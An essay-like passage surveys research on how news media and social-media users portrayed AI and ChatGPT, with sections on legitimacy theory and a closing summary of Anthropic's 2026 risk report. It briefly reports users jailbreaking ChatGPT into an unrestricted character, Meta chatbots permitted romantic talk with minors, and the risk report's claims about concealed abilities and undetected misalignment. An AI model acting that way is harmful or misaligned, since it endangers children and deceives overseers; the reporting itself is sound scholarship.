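The best-known early study of AI in the news is *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), by J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen of Oxford's Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism. They analysed eight months of reporting in six mainstream British outlets. According to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, nearly 60 per cent of the articles were about new industry products, announcements and initiatives, from running shoes to sex robots. Twelve per cent mentioned Elon Musk. Journalists rarely asked whether AI was the best solution to the problem.

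The same summary states that a third of the articles relied on industry sources. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, a later overview, instead gives the figure as 33 per cent of the unique sources. These claims differ because an article that quotes one executive and two professors has an industry source, but industry supplies only a third of its sources. Academics made up about 17 per cent of sources, according to the Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*. Industry was therefore the largest group the researchers reported, but on this count most sources came from elsewhere. The 60 per cent is better evidence that the debate was industry-led, because companies largely decided what there was to write about.

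Brennen pointed out that newsrooms had been cutting specialist reporters, including those who covered science and technology. A general reporter who needs a story quickly is more likely than a specialist to use a press release, and less likely to know which of its claims are new.

German coverage looked less commercial than British coverage. CAIS, a German centre for internet research, describes a study in which Fischer and Puschmann (2021) sorted more than 16,000 German articles and blog posts from 2005 to 2020 by topic. Business accounted for 42.5 per cent, society and politics for 31.5 per cent and technology for 26 per cent. Part of the difference may come from how articles were coded. An article about a new hiring program that discriminates against women is prompted by an industry product, but its topic could be social.

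### How a controversy cools

For the Canadian study *Entraîner l'actualité*, Dandurand, Blottière and colleagues used software to pick out names and topics in 7,244 articles that five publications printed between 2012 and 2021. They also interviewed 14 journalists. Nearly 45 per cent of the French-language articles appeared in the business pages, but this information was not available for the English-language articles. One journalist thought the press presented new technologies in a "wow" way 90 per cent of the time.

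A few computer scientists appeared repeatedly in the coverage. Yoshua Bengio, who founded the Montreal AI institute Mila, was mentioned nearly 500 times in 344 articles, while the most-cited critic, the physicist Stephen Hawking, was mentioned 71 times. Many of these scientists also advised companies or helped to run the bodies that distributed public research money. Yet the newspapers gave little attention to that funding, which came to more than a billion dollars.

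The Canadian researchers were especially interested in how arguments about AI end. A controversy in a newspaper can end because editors decide it is no longer news, whether or not anyone has solved the problem. Dandurand and colleagues give the example of Clearview AI, an American company that collected photographs from the internet for a face-recognition service. Its scandals only briefly interrupted the praise for AI. *From Industry Hype to Emerging Criticism* (Valderrama Barragán, Tironi and colleagues, 2025) cites the Canadian group's work for the idea that media can "freeze out" a controversy in this way.

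The language of ethics can also calm a dispute. Once critics and companies both talk about "responsible AI", a company can answer a complaint by publishing voluntary principles. Reporters then have a response to print, and the dispute may look settled even though the company has accepted no legal duty.

Coverage can also fade because there is less left to argue about, as when Clearview stopped offering its service in Canada in July 2020, while privacy regulators were investigating it. To show that newspapers froze out a controversy, a researcher would have to establish that the underlying problem continued after the stories stopped. Reporters also did not always calm controversy. Blottière (2023), in a thesis based on the same 14 interviews, describes how AI's lack of concrete results eventually led journalists to report its failures.

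The argument about favoured experts is also weak because it counts both praise and warnings as hype. Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge describe Bengio and his colleagues as advocates with an interest in AI's success. But they also treat the March 2023 letter, which Bengio signed and which asked laboratories to pause, as hype because it drew attention to "alarmist visions" of a distant future. It is hard to see what a computer scientist could tell a reporter that would not count as hype by this standard. "Distant" also looks like a poor description after three years of rapid progress in AI, whatever one thinks of the danger.

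### More warnings after ChatGPT

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, found that language about danger and risk took up a significantly larger share of AI coverage after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, though they point out that their method can't establish the cause. In Britain, an analysis of headlines from early 2023 found that only 13 per cent concerned helpful or otherwise positive uses, according to Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*. This doesn't establish a complete reversal since 2018, because the earlier British figure of 60 per cent counted stories about new products. A product story with a frightening headline could count towards both that 60 per cent and the 87 per cent of headlines that didn't concern positive uses.

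The choice of days studied can exaggerate the change in coverage. For *Hallucinating a political future*, Yadlin and Marciano (2024) collected 16,600 English-language items about ChatGPT from its first year, then closely read 294 from the three days with the most coverage. The two main political narratives they found were fear of the machine and fear of the people who might misuse it. On one of those days, the leading story was Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google to warn about AI. On another, Sam Altman testified before the US Senate, where senators wondered whether ChatGPT would resemble the printing press or the atomic bomb. Both events were likely to produce fearful stories, and coverage on more ordinary days might have been quite different.

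Valderrama Barragán and colleagues used software to sort nearly 7,000 Chilean articles from 2008 to 2023 into topics, and word lists to find critical issues. The emphasis on industry persisted in Chile, where technology was also prominent and American companies were highly visible. Critical issues were rare but growing. The researchers also report very rapid growth in coverage, but their database included only one of the four newspapers, *El Mercurio*, before December 2019, so some of that growth probably comes from the addition of the other three.

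Two studies of German newspapers cover almost the same months but disagree about who appears in the coverage. Matthias Kast and Martin Bürger presented the first, part of the ComAI group's research on communicative AI, at a conference in Cape Town in June 2026. Bruns (2026) reports in *German News Coverage of Communicative AI* that they examined some 3,800 articles from 13 newspapers between November 2022 and July 2024. People coded 460 of the articles, and a language model extended their coding to the rest. The main actors were businesses and politicians. Businesses tended to appear alongside frames of progress, while politicians and scientists appeared more often alongside risk. Few articles were ambivalent, but progress did not dominate overall.

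In *Who dominates the discourse on text-generative artificial intelligence?*, Lüders, Promies and colleagues (2026) studied ten German newspapers up to April 2024 and found scientists and entrepreneurs in nearly equal numbers. Country and period can't explain the difference. The most likely explanation is that Lüders and colleagues counted only people who speak in an article, and only in articles about AI that generates text. A minister whose bill a reporter describes, for example, may be an actor in the story without speaking.

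The way sources are grouped affects how much business appears to dominate coverage. Lüders and colleagues cite an American study from 2019 that found 258 business sources, 116 researchers and 94 other experts, such as ethicists. Business sources outnumber researchers by more than two to one, but if researchers and other experts are combined, the totals are 258 and 210. Lüders and colleagues therefore also classified people by what they know. Practical experience of developing AI, often from business, was more common than scientific knowledge of how the systems function or professional skill in assessing their effects. A newspaper can quote both a chief executive and a professor without quoting anyone who has independently evaluated the product.

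### What health stories leave out

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI as We Describe It*, compared how people presented language models for health in American news, research press releases, YouTube, TikTok and Reddit. They collected 62,783 items from December 2022 to December 2024 and used a language model to help remove those that weren't about using such models for health. This left 21,773 items, including 2,254 news articles and 634 press releases. Software then classified tone, framing and risks. On 100 items that people had also coded, its risk labels scored 0.74 for agreement with theirs, where 1 is perfect agreement.

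About three quarters of the news articles framed the subject through particular people or events, and just under a third placed it in a wider social or political context (an article could do both). News was the least positive of the five, with a roughly neutral tone.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that public discussion lacked a thorough account of the risks, which is much truer of TikTok and Reddit than of the news. Among news articles, 61.5 per cent mentioned risks to individuals and almost 79 per cent mentioned risks to information, such as invented citations. Information risks appeared in 57 per cent of press releases, so journalists evidently added many warnings that research institutions had left out.

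Fewer than 3 per cent of news articles explained that a language model generates likely text, which is why it can produce a citation that doesn't exist. Without this explanation, a reader may take an invented citation for an ordinary bug that the company will soon fix. The share was 31 per cent on YouTube, where the median transcript was 3,228 words long, compared with 898 for a news article. Journalists in the Canadian study also complained that they had little room for technical detail.

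### Whether American news is unusually gloomy

In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) compared 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. These published 8,924 articles mainly about AI from January 2022 to September 2024. Piper and Pearman used two language models to state the moral of each article and judge its tone, and did the same for 4,000 comparison articles that their search returned but that weren't mainly about AI.

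In North America, an AI article had a 33 per cent chance of being negative, compared with 13 to 15 per cent in the other regions. But the comparison articles from North America had a 41 per cent chance of being negative. American and Canadian journalists were therefore more negative about AI than journalists elsewhere, but less negative about it than about other subjects.

North American articles were also 15 percentage points more likely to have a cautionary moral, and the gap fell to 5 points when Piper and Pearman adjusted for tone. They attribute most of the caution to the region's generally negative news. The adjustment may remove too much, because a warning about AI itself makes an article more negative. The comparison with other subjects is better evidence for their view. English-language outlets in China and the Middle East write largely for foreigners, so their coverage may not resemble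 what most people there read.

*Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) describes earlier research that found the opposite, with American articles on generative AI more positive than those from other English-speaking countries. The choice of outlets probably explains more of the conflicting results than the period does, since both studies include ChatGPT's first year. In the earlier study, the positive tone came mostly from specialised and local publications, whereas Piper and Pearman chose major news organisations. The comparison groups also differ, because the earlier study included Britain and Australia, where coverage concentrated on regulation and security.

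### Five ways to frame the same product

Across these studies, five frames recur under various names. A newspaper could apply any of them to the essay marker.

| Frame | A possible headline | Where researchers found it |
|---|---|---|
| Race | "Rival rushes out its own essay marker" | American science news before the 1990s, and Bareis's *New York Times* sample |
| Breakthrough | "AI masters the school essay" | The same science news, and German stories of technological progress |
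| Threat | "Will AI replace your child's teacher?" | A growing share of coverage after ChatGPT |
| Tool | "How one school saves ten hours a week" | British product stories in 2018, and many health stories |
| Explainer | "What an AI essay marker does" | Quite a number of German articles |

The race and breakthrough frames are much older than chatbots. Valderrama Barragán and colleagues note that Dorothy Nelkin described both in the 1990s, including a "breakthrough syndrome" in which journalists present slow, cumulative research as isolated discoveries. This is less misleading when there really is a breakthrough, as there has been several times in AI, so reporters still have to find out whether an announcement describes one.

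No study measured all five frames in the same way, so nobody can rank them. Counts of explainers, for example, depend heavily on how a study defines explanation. Kast and Bürger found a fair number of explainers in Germany, while Zhou and colleagues found almost no explanation in American health news. These findings can both be right, because a journalist can explain what a chatbot is for, what it costs and who makes it without describing how it produces a sentence.

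Wording can change the frame within a single article. "The AI decided that the essay was weak" suggests a mind, while "the software gave the essay a low mark" suggests a tool. *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media* examines 18,032 articles from 15 outlets and finds that descriptions of AI as human-like are not dominant and vary more by outlet than by region. This suggests that house style could change them.

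### Meta's rules for its chatbots

Reporters can also give a product a meaning that its maker tried to avoid. In the spring of 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, presented AI as possible company for people who want more friends. That August, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules for its chatbots, a document of more than 200 pages, permitted them to hold romantic conversations with children.

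Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, but called the passages erroneous and said it had removed them after Reuters asked about it. The day after the story appeared, US senator Josh Hawley announced an investigation. By the end of the month, 44 attorneys general had written to Meta and other AI companies, and Meta had said it was training its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers. In September the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Meta and six other companies to explain how they protected children who used chatbots as companions. In January 2026 Meta announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters until a new version was ready.

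The evidence that journalism caused the first change is unusually good, because Meta linked the removal to the reporter's questions. The later changes also had other causes. By January, Meta was about to go on trial in New Mexico over children's safety on its platforms, and bereaved parents had sued other chatbot makers.

Horwitz had already reported in *The Wall Street Journal* in April 2025 that Meta's chatbots held sexual conversations with test accounts registered to minors. Meta made some changes but dismissed the tests as contrived, much as Microsoft could attribute its Bing chatbot's declaration of love to an unusually long conversation. Meta could not dismiss the August document this way, because its own staff had written and approved it. Like the education reporter with her embargoed briefing, Horwitz depended on information from inside a company, but Meta had not prepared this information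 for the press.

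## How users interpret a launch on social media

Anyone who tries a new chatbot can publish an opinion of it within minutes, without waiting for an embargo to end or an editor to approve it. Users wrote millions of posts about ChatGPT in its first weeks, and researchers have used them to study public opinion of it. These posts are hard to interpret because a fall in the share of favourable ones may mean that people changed their minds or that different people are posting. Most readers also saw only a small and unusual part of what users had posted.

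### Who posted about ChatGPT

Rauchfleisch and colleagues collected 3,793,601 tweets that mentioned ChatGPT, written by 1,606,270 users between its launch on 30 November 2022 and 1 February 2023. They wanted to know how a user's job and country related to when the user first posted and whether the posts were favourable.

The researchers used GPT-4o mini, one of OpenAI's own models, to label each tweet's stance towards ChatGPT as positive, neutral or negative. They also used it to infer users' countries from the location in their profiles, and their jobs from how they described themselves. They then looked up each job in O*NET, an American database that rates the level of writing, programming and mathematics an occupation requires.

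The labels were fairly reliable. One of the researchers checked 500 tweets and agreed with the model's labels for 87 per cent of them. People also disagree on such labels, and three people who labelled an earlier 500 tweets reached an agreement score of 0.67, where 1 is perfect. Two of the researchers also checked a sample of 200 users. Only 66 had an identifiable job, and both researchers found the model's choice reasonable for 89 per cent of those. The country labels were less certain, and seemed right for about 83 per cent of users when the researchers read their whole profiles.

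About 51 per cent of the tweets were neutral and 31 per cent positive, which leaves 18 per cent negative.

### How jobs and countries mattered

The researchers analysed stance with a multinomial model, which estimates the odds that a tweet is positive rather than neutral, or negative rather than neutral. Across all the tweets, there were about six positive ones for every ten neutral ones. The coefficient for mathematics was 0.087, so the odds of a positive rather than neutral tweet were 9 per cent higher (exp(0.087) ≈ 1.09) in jobs that require one more level of mathematics. That would mean about 6.5 positive tweets for every ten neutral ones. The coefficient for writing was −0.104, so the odds were 10 per cent lower in jobs that require one more level of writing, which would mean about 5.4 positive tweets for every ten neutral ones.

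The study used a Cox model to compare how quickly people first posted about ChatGPT. The coefficient for programming was 0.095, which gives a hazard ratio of 1.10. If 100 people from a group that hadn't yet posted did so on a given day, about 110 would do so from an equally large group whose jobs required one more level of programming.

The table gives the main results in this form. Hofstede's country scores, explained below, run from 0 to 100, so the table compares countries 50 points apart.

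| Difference between users | Positive rather than neutral | Negative rather than neutral | Rate of joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more level of mathematics | 9% higher odds | 6% lower odds | No clear difference |
| One more level of writing | 10% lower odds | No clear difference | 3% lower |
| One more level of programming | No clear difference | No clear difference | 10% higher |
| 50 points more individualism | About 14% lower odds | About 35% higher odds | About 16% higher |
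| 50 points more uncertainty avoidance | About 10% lower odds | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| 50 points more power distance | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |

The differences between jobs are modest. For writing, users' jobs typically differed from the average by only about 0.6 of a level, so one level is a large step. Programming varies more, and people in the most programming-heavy jobs joined at a rate about 59 per cent higher than people whose jobs required none. The timing model can't show who was likely to stay silent, because everyone in the data posted eventually.

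Rauchfleisch and colleagues attribute the job results to economic self-interest, because ChatGPT might help a statistician but replace a copywriter. They admit that ethical objections also play a part. On 10 December 2022, a user described publishing a children's book made with ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney. Writers and artists responded angrily, and many complained about stolen artwork and poor children's books as well as lost income.

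*Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter* (Miyazaki et al., 2023) found that people in occupations more exposed to AI were generally more positive about it. On one measure the correlation was 0.71, but it fell to 0.47 when illustrators, by far the most negative group, were excluded. This suggests that people don't resent AI simply because it affects their work, though "exposure" here includes AI that helps people as well as AI that replaces them.

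The country scores come from the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede. Individualism is how far people are expected to look after themselves rather than a wider group. Uncertainty avoidance is discomfort with ambiguity, and power distance is how far people accept unequal power. Users in more individualistic countries joined earlier and were more critical.

These scores describe countries, so a programmer in Stockholm and a nurse in Malmö get the same one. Rauchfleisch and colleagues can use them to show that tweets from individualistic countries were more negative, but not that individualistic people were more negative. An American survey they cite found that more individualistic people viewed AI more favourably, and both findings could be true. Individualistic countries also tend to be richer, and the researchers did not include wealth in their models. Their suggestion that people in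 such countries saw a threat to personal autonomy is therefore only a guess.

### When the average changes but people don't

Rauchfleisch and colleagues conclude, in both the working paper and the peer-reviewed version, that the discussion became more critical mainly because sceptical people joined it, rather than because early enthusiasts changed their minds. A shift caused by a change in who takes part is called a composition effect.

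Suppose 800 technical users and 200 writers post about a chatbot in its first week. Half of the technical users (400 people) and 20 per cent of the writers (40 people) are positive, which is 44 per cent of everyone posting. A month later, 300 technical users and 700 writers are posting, with the same share of each group positive. Now 150 technical users and 140 writers are positive, so the overall share has fallen to 29 per cent even though nobody has changed their mind.

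But the same figures could also result from people changing their minds. If the group had stayed at 800 and 200 while the positive share of technical users fell from 50 to about 31 per cent, the overall positive share would also be 29 per cent. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to follow the same people over time.

The models that Rauchfleisch and colleagues report do not separate differences between early and late joiners from a change in everyone's opinions over time. Their most direct evidence is an additional model that gives each user an average score between −1 (negative) and +1 (positive). The score falls by about 0.001 for each day later that a user joined the discussion, or roughly 0.06 over the nine weeks. But someone who joined in late January could only post in late January. If everyone had become less enthusiastic by then, late joiners would look more sceptical even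 if they had the same opinions as everyone else.

That model also controls for users' jobs and countries, so the arrival of more writers can't explain the fall it measures. Sceptical programmers may have joined after enthusiastic ones, but that would be a different composition effect from the one Rauchfleisch and colleagues emphasise. The earlier results don't strongly support their explanation either. Programming skill predicted early arrival but not a positive stance, while mathematical skill predicted a positive stance but not early arrival. Only writing was linked to both in the expected way. Individualism worked in the opposite direction, because users in the more critical countries joined first.

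The results are also uncertain because the timing model covers only the 312,858 users whose job and country were both known, about a fifth of the total. People who name their job on Twitter may be there partly to promote their work, and they may react to a new tool differently from anonymous users. The results barely changed when the researchers added users with a known job but no known country. This suggests that the missing countries made little difference, but the check leaves out users without a known job. The researchers also have automated mood labels for those users' tweets, so they could check whether their mood changed in the same way.

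A better test would compare the December and January tweets of everyone who posted in both months. It would still miss people who lost interest and stopped posting.

Miyazaki and colleagues came closer to such a test. They sampled 3,000 users, 100 from each of 30 occupations, and examined their posts with AI hashtags for 60 days before and after each user's first mention of a generative AI tool. The users posted about AI more often afterwards, but their overall tone did not change, which is consistent with fairly stable attitudes. However, the posts were about AI in general, and many users had first mentioned a different tool before ChatGPT existed.

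Other researchers found a similar fall in enthusiasm, but average sentiment alone can't show what caused it. Fütterer, Fischer and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT in education*, analysed 16.7 million tweets from almost the same two months. Nearly all the tweets were positive in the first days, but the daily split moved towards 40 per cent positive, 30 per cent neutral and 30 per cent negative. They suggest this may be partly because the people tweeting became more diverse. *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) attributes a drop over the first 100 days to disillusionment, in line with Gartner's hype cycle.

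*Investigating Quantitative-Qualitative Topical Preference* (2023) reports that early users in Japan speculated more about the future of the technology, while later ones expressed a wider range of viewpoints. The newcomers may have brought new concerns, though everyone also had more to discuss by then. The arrival of sceptics probably contributed to the change in mood, but nobody has shown that it was the main cause.

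### Later launches on Reddit

Reddit posts allow comparisons across several years of launches. Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, collected 668,063 posts from 20 Reddit forums about AI systems, written between October 2022 and December 2025. They used language models to classify the posts by system, tone and theme, and compared equal periods before and after each release.

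Reddit posts were much more negative than Twitter posts in ChatGPT's first weeks. Overall, 38 per cent of posts were negative and 20 per cent positive. The negative share for OpenAI rose from 27 per cent in late 2022 to 46 per cent in late 2025, while its positive share hardly changed. Anthropic's positive share rose from about 20 to 35 per cent between late 2023 and late 2025. People who join a forum about a chatbot are likely to be heavy users, who have more occasion to complain, so neither trend is a reliable measure of public opinion. Chatbots may also have written some of the posts, and Rahimzadeh and colleagues could not detect these.

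Reactions to particular releases are more informative because they include what people were complaining about. After OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, the share of posts about a gap between expectations and reality rose by 19.4 percentage points, the largest rise of any theme in the data. Most of these users were asking why they couldn't yet use the live conversation they had seen demonstrated, not criticising the model's writing. The demonstration had persuaded them, which made the wait more annoying. After GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o the following year, the share of negative posts rose by 10.3 points. Claude 4 had the most favourable reception, with the share of negative posts falling by 10.5 points. The model arrived as Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, became widely available, so users may have been praising the tool as much as the model.

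R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, drew the worst reaction, with the negative share of posts rising by 16 points. But the number of posts about R1 alone also rose, from 119 before the release to 2,253 after it. If the original users had written another 119 posts, these would have made up only about 5 per cent of the later total. The comparison is therefore mostly between a few early enthusiasts and many newcomers. Many of the newcomers complained that the service was down, while others admired R1's technical quality and price. Part of the negative reaction therefore came from high demand for the model, so a count of negative posts is a poor measure of whether it failed.

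### Everyday complaints and bursts of attention

Users' complaints about ChatGPT only partly matched what AI ethics scholars had been writing about. In *ChatGPT in the public eye*, Cohen, Khavkin and colleagues (2024) studied English tweets from 13 February to 4 June 2023. They were interested in "ordinary ethics", an anthropological term for how people judge right and wrong in daily life, rather than the rules philosophers or lawyers propose.

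The analysis covered 178,416 tweets, left from an initial 368,359 after removing duplicates and any that nobody had responded to. ChatGPT itself sorted them into topics. The topic it named "Ethics" made up 14 per cent and covered familiar issues such as bias and accountability. "Concerns" made up 28 per cent and was more about problems specific to a machine that writes, such as invented citations, banal prose and the possibility that it might make everyone's work sound alike.

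The topics "Concerns" and "Ethics" together account for 42 per cent of the tweets, which Cohen and colleagues describe as apparently critical. This overestimates criticism, because only 52 per cent of the tweets in "Concerns" and 42 per cent of those in "Ethics" were negative. About a fifth of all the tweets were both negative and in one of these topics. The researchers also searched for tweets that combined ChatGPT's name with words such as "great", "fake", "wrong" and "dangerous", so someone who simply asked it for a recipe was less likely to appear in the data.

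Journalists and academics wrote many of the most popular tweets about ethics, while creative professionals and ordinary users were more prominent in "Concerns". Cohen and colleagues infer that academic ideas about AI ethics had spread to the public. This is plausible for accountability, but some users who complained about bias said ChatGPT was too left-wing. One objected that it told jokes about men but refused to tell one about women. People probably got that complaint from political arguments rather than from AI research.

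Ng and Chow (2024), in *Powerful tool or too powerful?*, looked for days when attention to ChatGPT jumped, rather than sorting all the tweets into topics. They collected 4,251,662 English tweets from ChatGPT's first three months and measured how far each day's count rose above the quieter days around it. They found 23 peaks and examined the six largest, reading replies and a sample of the 100 most-liked tweets.

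Attention first peaked when ChatGPT passed a million users. Later peaks were mostly about how people were using the chatbot or what they had found by testing it. Users discussed using it for business, passing exams with it, and its uneven treatment of political, racial and religious groups. In one popular kind of test, they asked it to choose between using a racial slur and setting off an atomic bomb. At the last peak, people argued over whether it was anything more than a mirror of human writing. Attention could rise again without an announcement from OpenAI because users kept finding new things to show one another.

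Ng and Chow found complaints about invented facts and citations from the first peak onwards, but Miyazaki and colleagues saw little sign of this problem in their data. This may be because Miyazaki and colleagues looked at only the five largest topics for each occupation they examined. A complaint can be common across many occupations without being among the five largest topics in any of them.

### How a few answers come to represent a chatbot

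Users choose which screenshots to post much as companies choose clips for a demonstration, but users may prefer the worst result to the best. Ng and Chow describe users who told ChatGPT to play a character free of its usual restrictions, then presented its answer as evidence of hidden bias. Other people see the screenshot, respond to it and try the same request. Twitter's default feed ranked posts partly by how likely people were to respond, so a surprising answer could reach far more readers than a useful one.

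Selective posting and sharing can make a chatbot's rare failures look common. Suppose a chatbot gives an absurd answer 2 per cent of the time. Users post screenshots of a fifth of the absurd answers but only one in a hundred ordinary ones. Out of 10,000 answers, they post 40 absurd ones and 98 ordinary ones, so 29 per cent of the screenshots show a failure. If each absurd screenshot reaches ten times as many people as an ordinary one, failures make up 80 per cent of what readers see. Brilliant answers can become overrepresented in the same way.

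Likes were spread very unevenly across the tweets that Fütterer and colleagues collected. At least half of the tweets had none and three quarters had no more than one, while the most popular had 176,848.

A single popular post may even have changed the results of a study. Ng and Chow list the most frequent negative phrases for each week, counting retweets. Their list for 12 to 18 December includes "stolen artwork", "absolute minimal effort" and "get rich-quick scheme". Rauchfleisch and colleagues reproduce in an appendix a widely retweeted response to the children's book made with AI, and it contains all three phrases in nearly the same words. It seems very likely that thousands of people retweeted one illustrator's complaint and so made its wording look typical of the whole week. Their retweets show that they wanted to pass the complaint on, but not that they had reached the same view independently.

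Users shared more varied screenshots of ChatGPT than the famous examples suggest. Miyazaki and colleagues identified images of ChatGPT conversations by the colours of the page and extracted 93,623 requests from them. The largest topic was Covid vaccination, with 650 requests, followed by rap lyrics with 637. Translation, games, poems and recipes were also in the top ten, but the ten topics together made up only about 5 per cent of the requests. Users tended to write more positively about poems and rap than about vaccines, so a reader who saw mostly playful screenshots would also have seen some of the friendliest comments.

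The uses that seemed typical also varied by platform. *Cross-platform social dynamics* compares comments about ChatGPT and finds that image generation stood out on Instagram, education on Facebook and creative writing on Reddit. The librarian first encountered ChatGPT through her cousin's sonnet. On Facebook, she might instead have seen an argument about plagiarism and thought of the chatbot as a problem for her school before reading anything it wrote.

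## How a new technology gains or loses legitimacy

A school librarian who has seen a hundred screenshots of ChatGPT knows what people do with it, but not whether she should use it to answer a parent's letter. She will probably look at what the head teacher allows, what other librarians do and whether anyone has got into trouble for using it.

Suchman's *Managing Legitimacy* (1995) distinguishes three forms of legitimacy. Pragmatic legitimacy rests on an audience's self-interest, moral legitimacy on its approval, and cognitive legitimacy on whether people understand something and take it for granted. These categories suit products, such as essay-marking software, as well as organisations.

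| Form | Test question | What a teacher might answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Does it do something for me? | "It saves me six hours a week." |
| Moral | Is it the right thing to do? | "A child who writes an essay deserves a human reader." |
| Cognitive | Do I know what kind of thing it is, and does it seem normal? | "It's a sort of spellchecker, and every school has one." |

One teacher could give all three answers. A discount might improve the first but would hardly affect the second, which doesn't depend on what the teacher gains. The third depends on how people categorise the marker, a process Reinecke and Bommel describe as largely subconscious. Teachers will immediately ask whether the marker is fair if they think of it as an examiner, but may never ask if they think of it as a spellchecker.

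*Ghost Framing Theory* (Nyilasy, 2026) summarises later research that also separates propriety, a person's own judgement, from validity, the belief that people in general approve. The librarian may think the chatbot improper but say nothing because she believes everyone else has accepted it. If most of her colleagues are doing the same, nobody objects even though most of them disapprove. She can't ask everyone in her profession, so her idea of what others think comes largely from news stories, posts and official rules.

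### Edison's imitation of gas

When Thomas Edison began work on electric light, large American cities had relied on gas lighting for more than 50 years. Stanford GSB's *Edison and the Electric Light (A)* describes the gas companies as very profitable and entrenched in politics, so Edison could expect resistance from them and their customers. According to Commonplace, he walked the streets and filled hundreds of notebook pages with notes on how people used gas and how companies metered it. In 1878 he was also promoting his bulb without telling the press that it was still only an idea.

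Hargadon and Douglas (2001) argue in *When innovations meet institutions* that Edison deliberately made his electric lighting system resemble gas. He generated electricity at a central station, just as gas companies produced gas, and made his lamps about as bright as gas lights. He incorporated his business as a gas company and, at enormous expense, used meters like those of gas companies. Because the light and the bill were familiar, customers could treat electricity as an improved kind of gas.

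Hargadon and Douglas call this "robust design". Its details make a new technology familiar but leave room for people's understanding and use of it to change. Edison's customers bought lighting, and the same kind of wiring later powered irons and radios. Hargadon and Douglas contrast this with Edison's phonograph and the early online service Prodigy, which they think were too radical for people to make sense of. The makers of TiVo, a computer that recorded television, followed Edison's approach to lighting by presenting it as a slightly better video recorder.

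In *Designing the Revolution*, Hargadon (2013) goes further, arguing that the fate of innovations depends less on technical superiority than on the details of their design. The Edison case can't establish this, because electric lamps also had no flame and didn't blacken the ceiling, so they might have succeeded without looking like gas lamps. The phonograph later sold in huge numbers as a music player, which suggests that people needed a use for it more than a familiar shape. A fairer test would be to have judges rate how familiar a range of new products seem before launch, then check whether the ratings predict which ones people adopt.

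Familiar design also has a drawback. Customers knew they could smell a gas leak, but that did not help them detect a live wire. ChatGPT's text box looks like a messaging app, so people could use it without instructions, but they were used to messaging people, who know when they are guessing.

### Nuclear power in the Netherlands

In *Cultural legitimacy and framing struggles in innovation journeys*, Geels and Verhees (2011) follow Dutch nuclear power from 1945 to 1986. They treat legitimacy as the outcome of a contest in which groups perform on public stages to influence audiences who can provide money, protection or support. Supporters created nuclear power's legitimacy in the 1950s and 1960s. An anti-nuclear movement contested it in the 1970s and halted the technology's progress, although nuclear power should have been even easier to accept than Edison's lamps because it brought households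 the same electricity through the same sockets.

Supporters of nuclear power made their case at events including a 1957 exhibition at Schiphol airport, where hundreds of thousands of people came to learn about the atom. Nuclear power stations opened at Dodewaard in 1969 and Borssele in 1973. Then the Dutch government added 3 per cent to electricity bills to help pay for an experimental reactor at Kalkar, just across the German border. Opponents could now point to a charge on every household's bill, and a distant technical project became a dispute over what citizens could be made to support. Some people refused to pay the charge.

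The power stations produced electricity throughout, so nuclear power's pragmatic legitimacy suffered less than its moral legitimacy. Gas supply mattered as well as public framing. The Netherlands had a huge gas field at Groningen and could manage without more reactors. In early 1986 the government decided to build some anyway, but it suspended the plan after the Chernobyl disaster that April. France received the same news and kept its reactor programme, which suggests the disaster did most damage where legitimacy was already weak, though France also had far less gas.

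The loss of legitimacy wasn't permanent either. The Borssele nuclear plant kept running, and since 2021 Dutch governments have planned new reactors, now with climate change as a leading argument.

### Borrowing a reputation

A new company has little record of its own, so it may rely on that of an established partner. OpenAI's partner was Microsoft, which invested $1 billion in it in 2019 and announced a much larger investment on 23 January 2023. Rauchfleisch and colleagues count Microsoft's endorsement among the likely reasons that people discussed ChatGPT more than DALL·E. This explanation is doubtful for the first weeks, because ChatGPT was famous well before the new investment, and DALL·E came from the same company with the same partner.

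Microsoft's backing probably mattered more to businesses. A manager who would hesitate to send company documents to a young laboratory could now buy OpenAI's models from the firm that already supplied the office software. An investment is also more convincing than praise because the investor can lose money. But Microsoft's investment is evidence that it expected a profit, which has little bearing on whether schools should use the product. The association can also hurt the backer. When Bing's chatbot, which ran on an OpenAI model, declared its love for a reporter, Microsoft had to answer for it.

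An expert's endorsement deserves the most weight when the expertise matches the claim. The board of the blood-testing company Theranos included two former US secretaries of state, Henry Kissinger and George Shultz, neither of whom was specially qualified to judge a blood test. In 2022 a jury convicted the company's founder, Elizabeth Holmes, of defrauding investors. A specialist in testing could establish whether the essay marker's marks agree with those of experienced teachers, but the specialist's view on whether children should have a machine as their reader deserves no extra weight.

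### METR's review of Anthropic

Independent evaluators are supposed to supply the relevant expertise. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models, including catastrophic harm from misalignment, where an AI system acts on aims its makers didn't intend. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on that report, notes that the company had raised its own rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

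Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases that rating on four claims: that the company's models are unlikely to be concealing strong abilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, that severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit much of the remaining harm. The report also includes a review in which Claude, Anthropic's own model, endorses the assessment, though this can hardly count as independent support.

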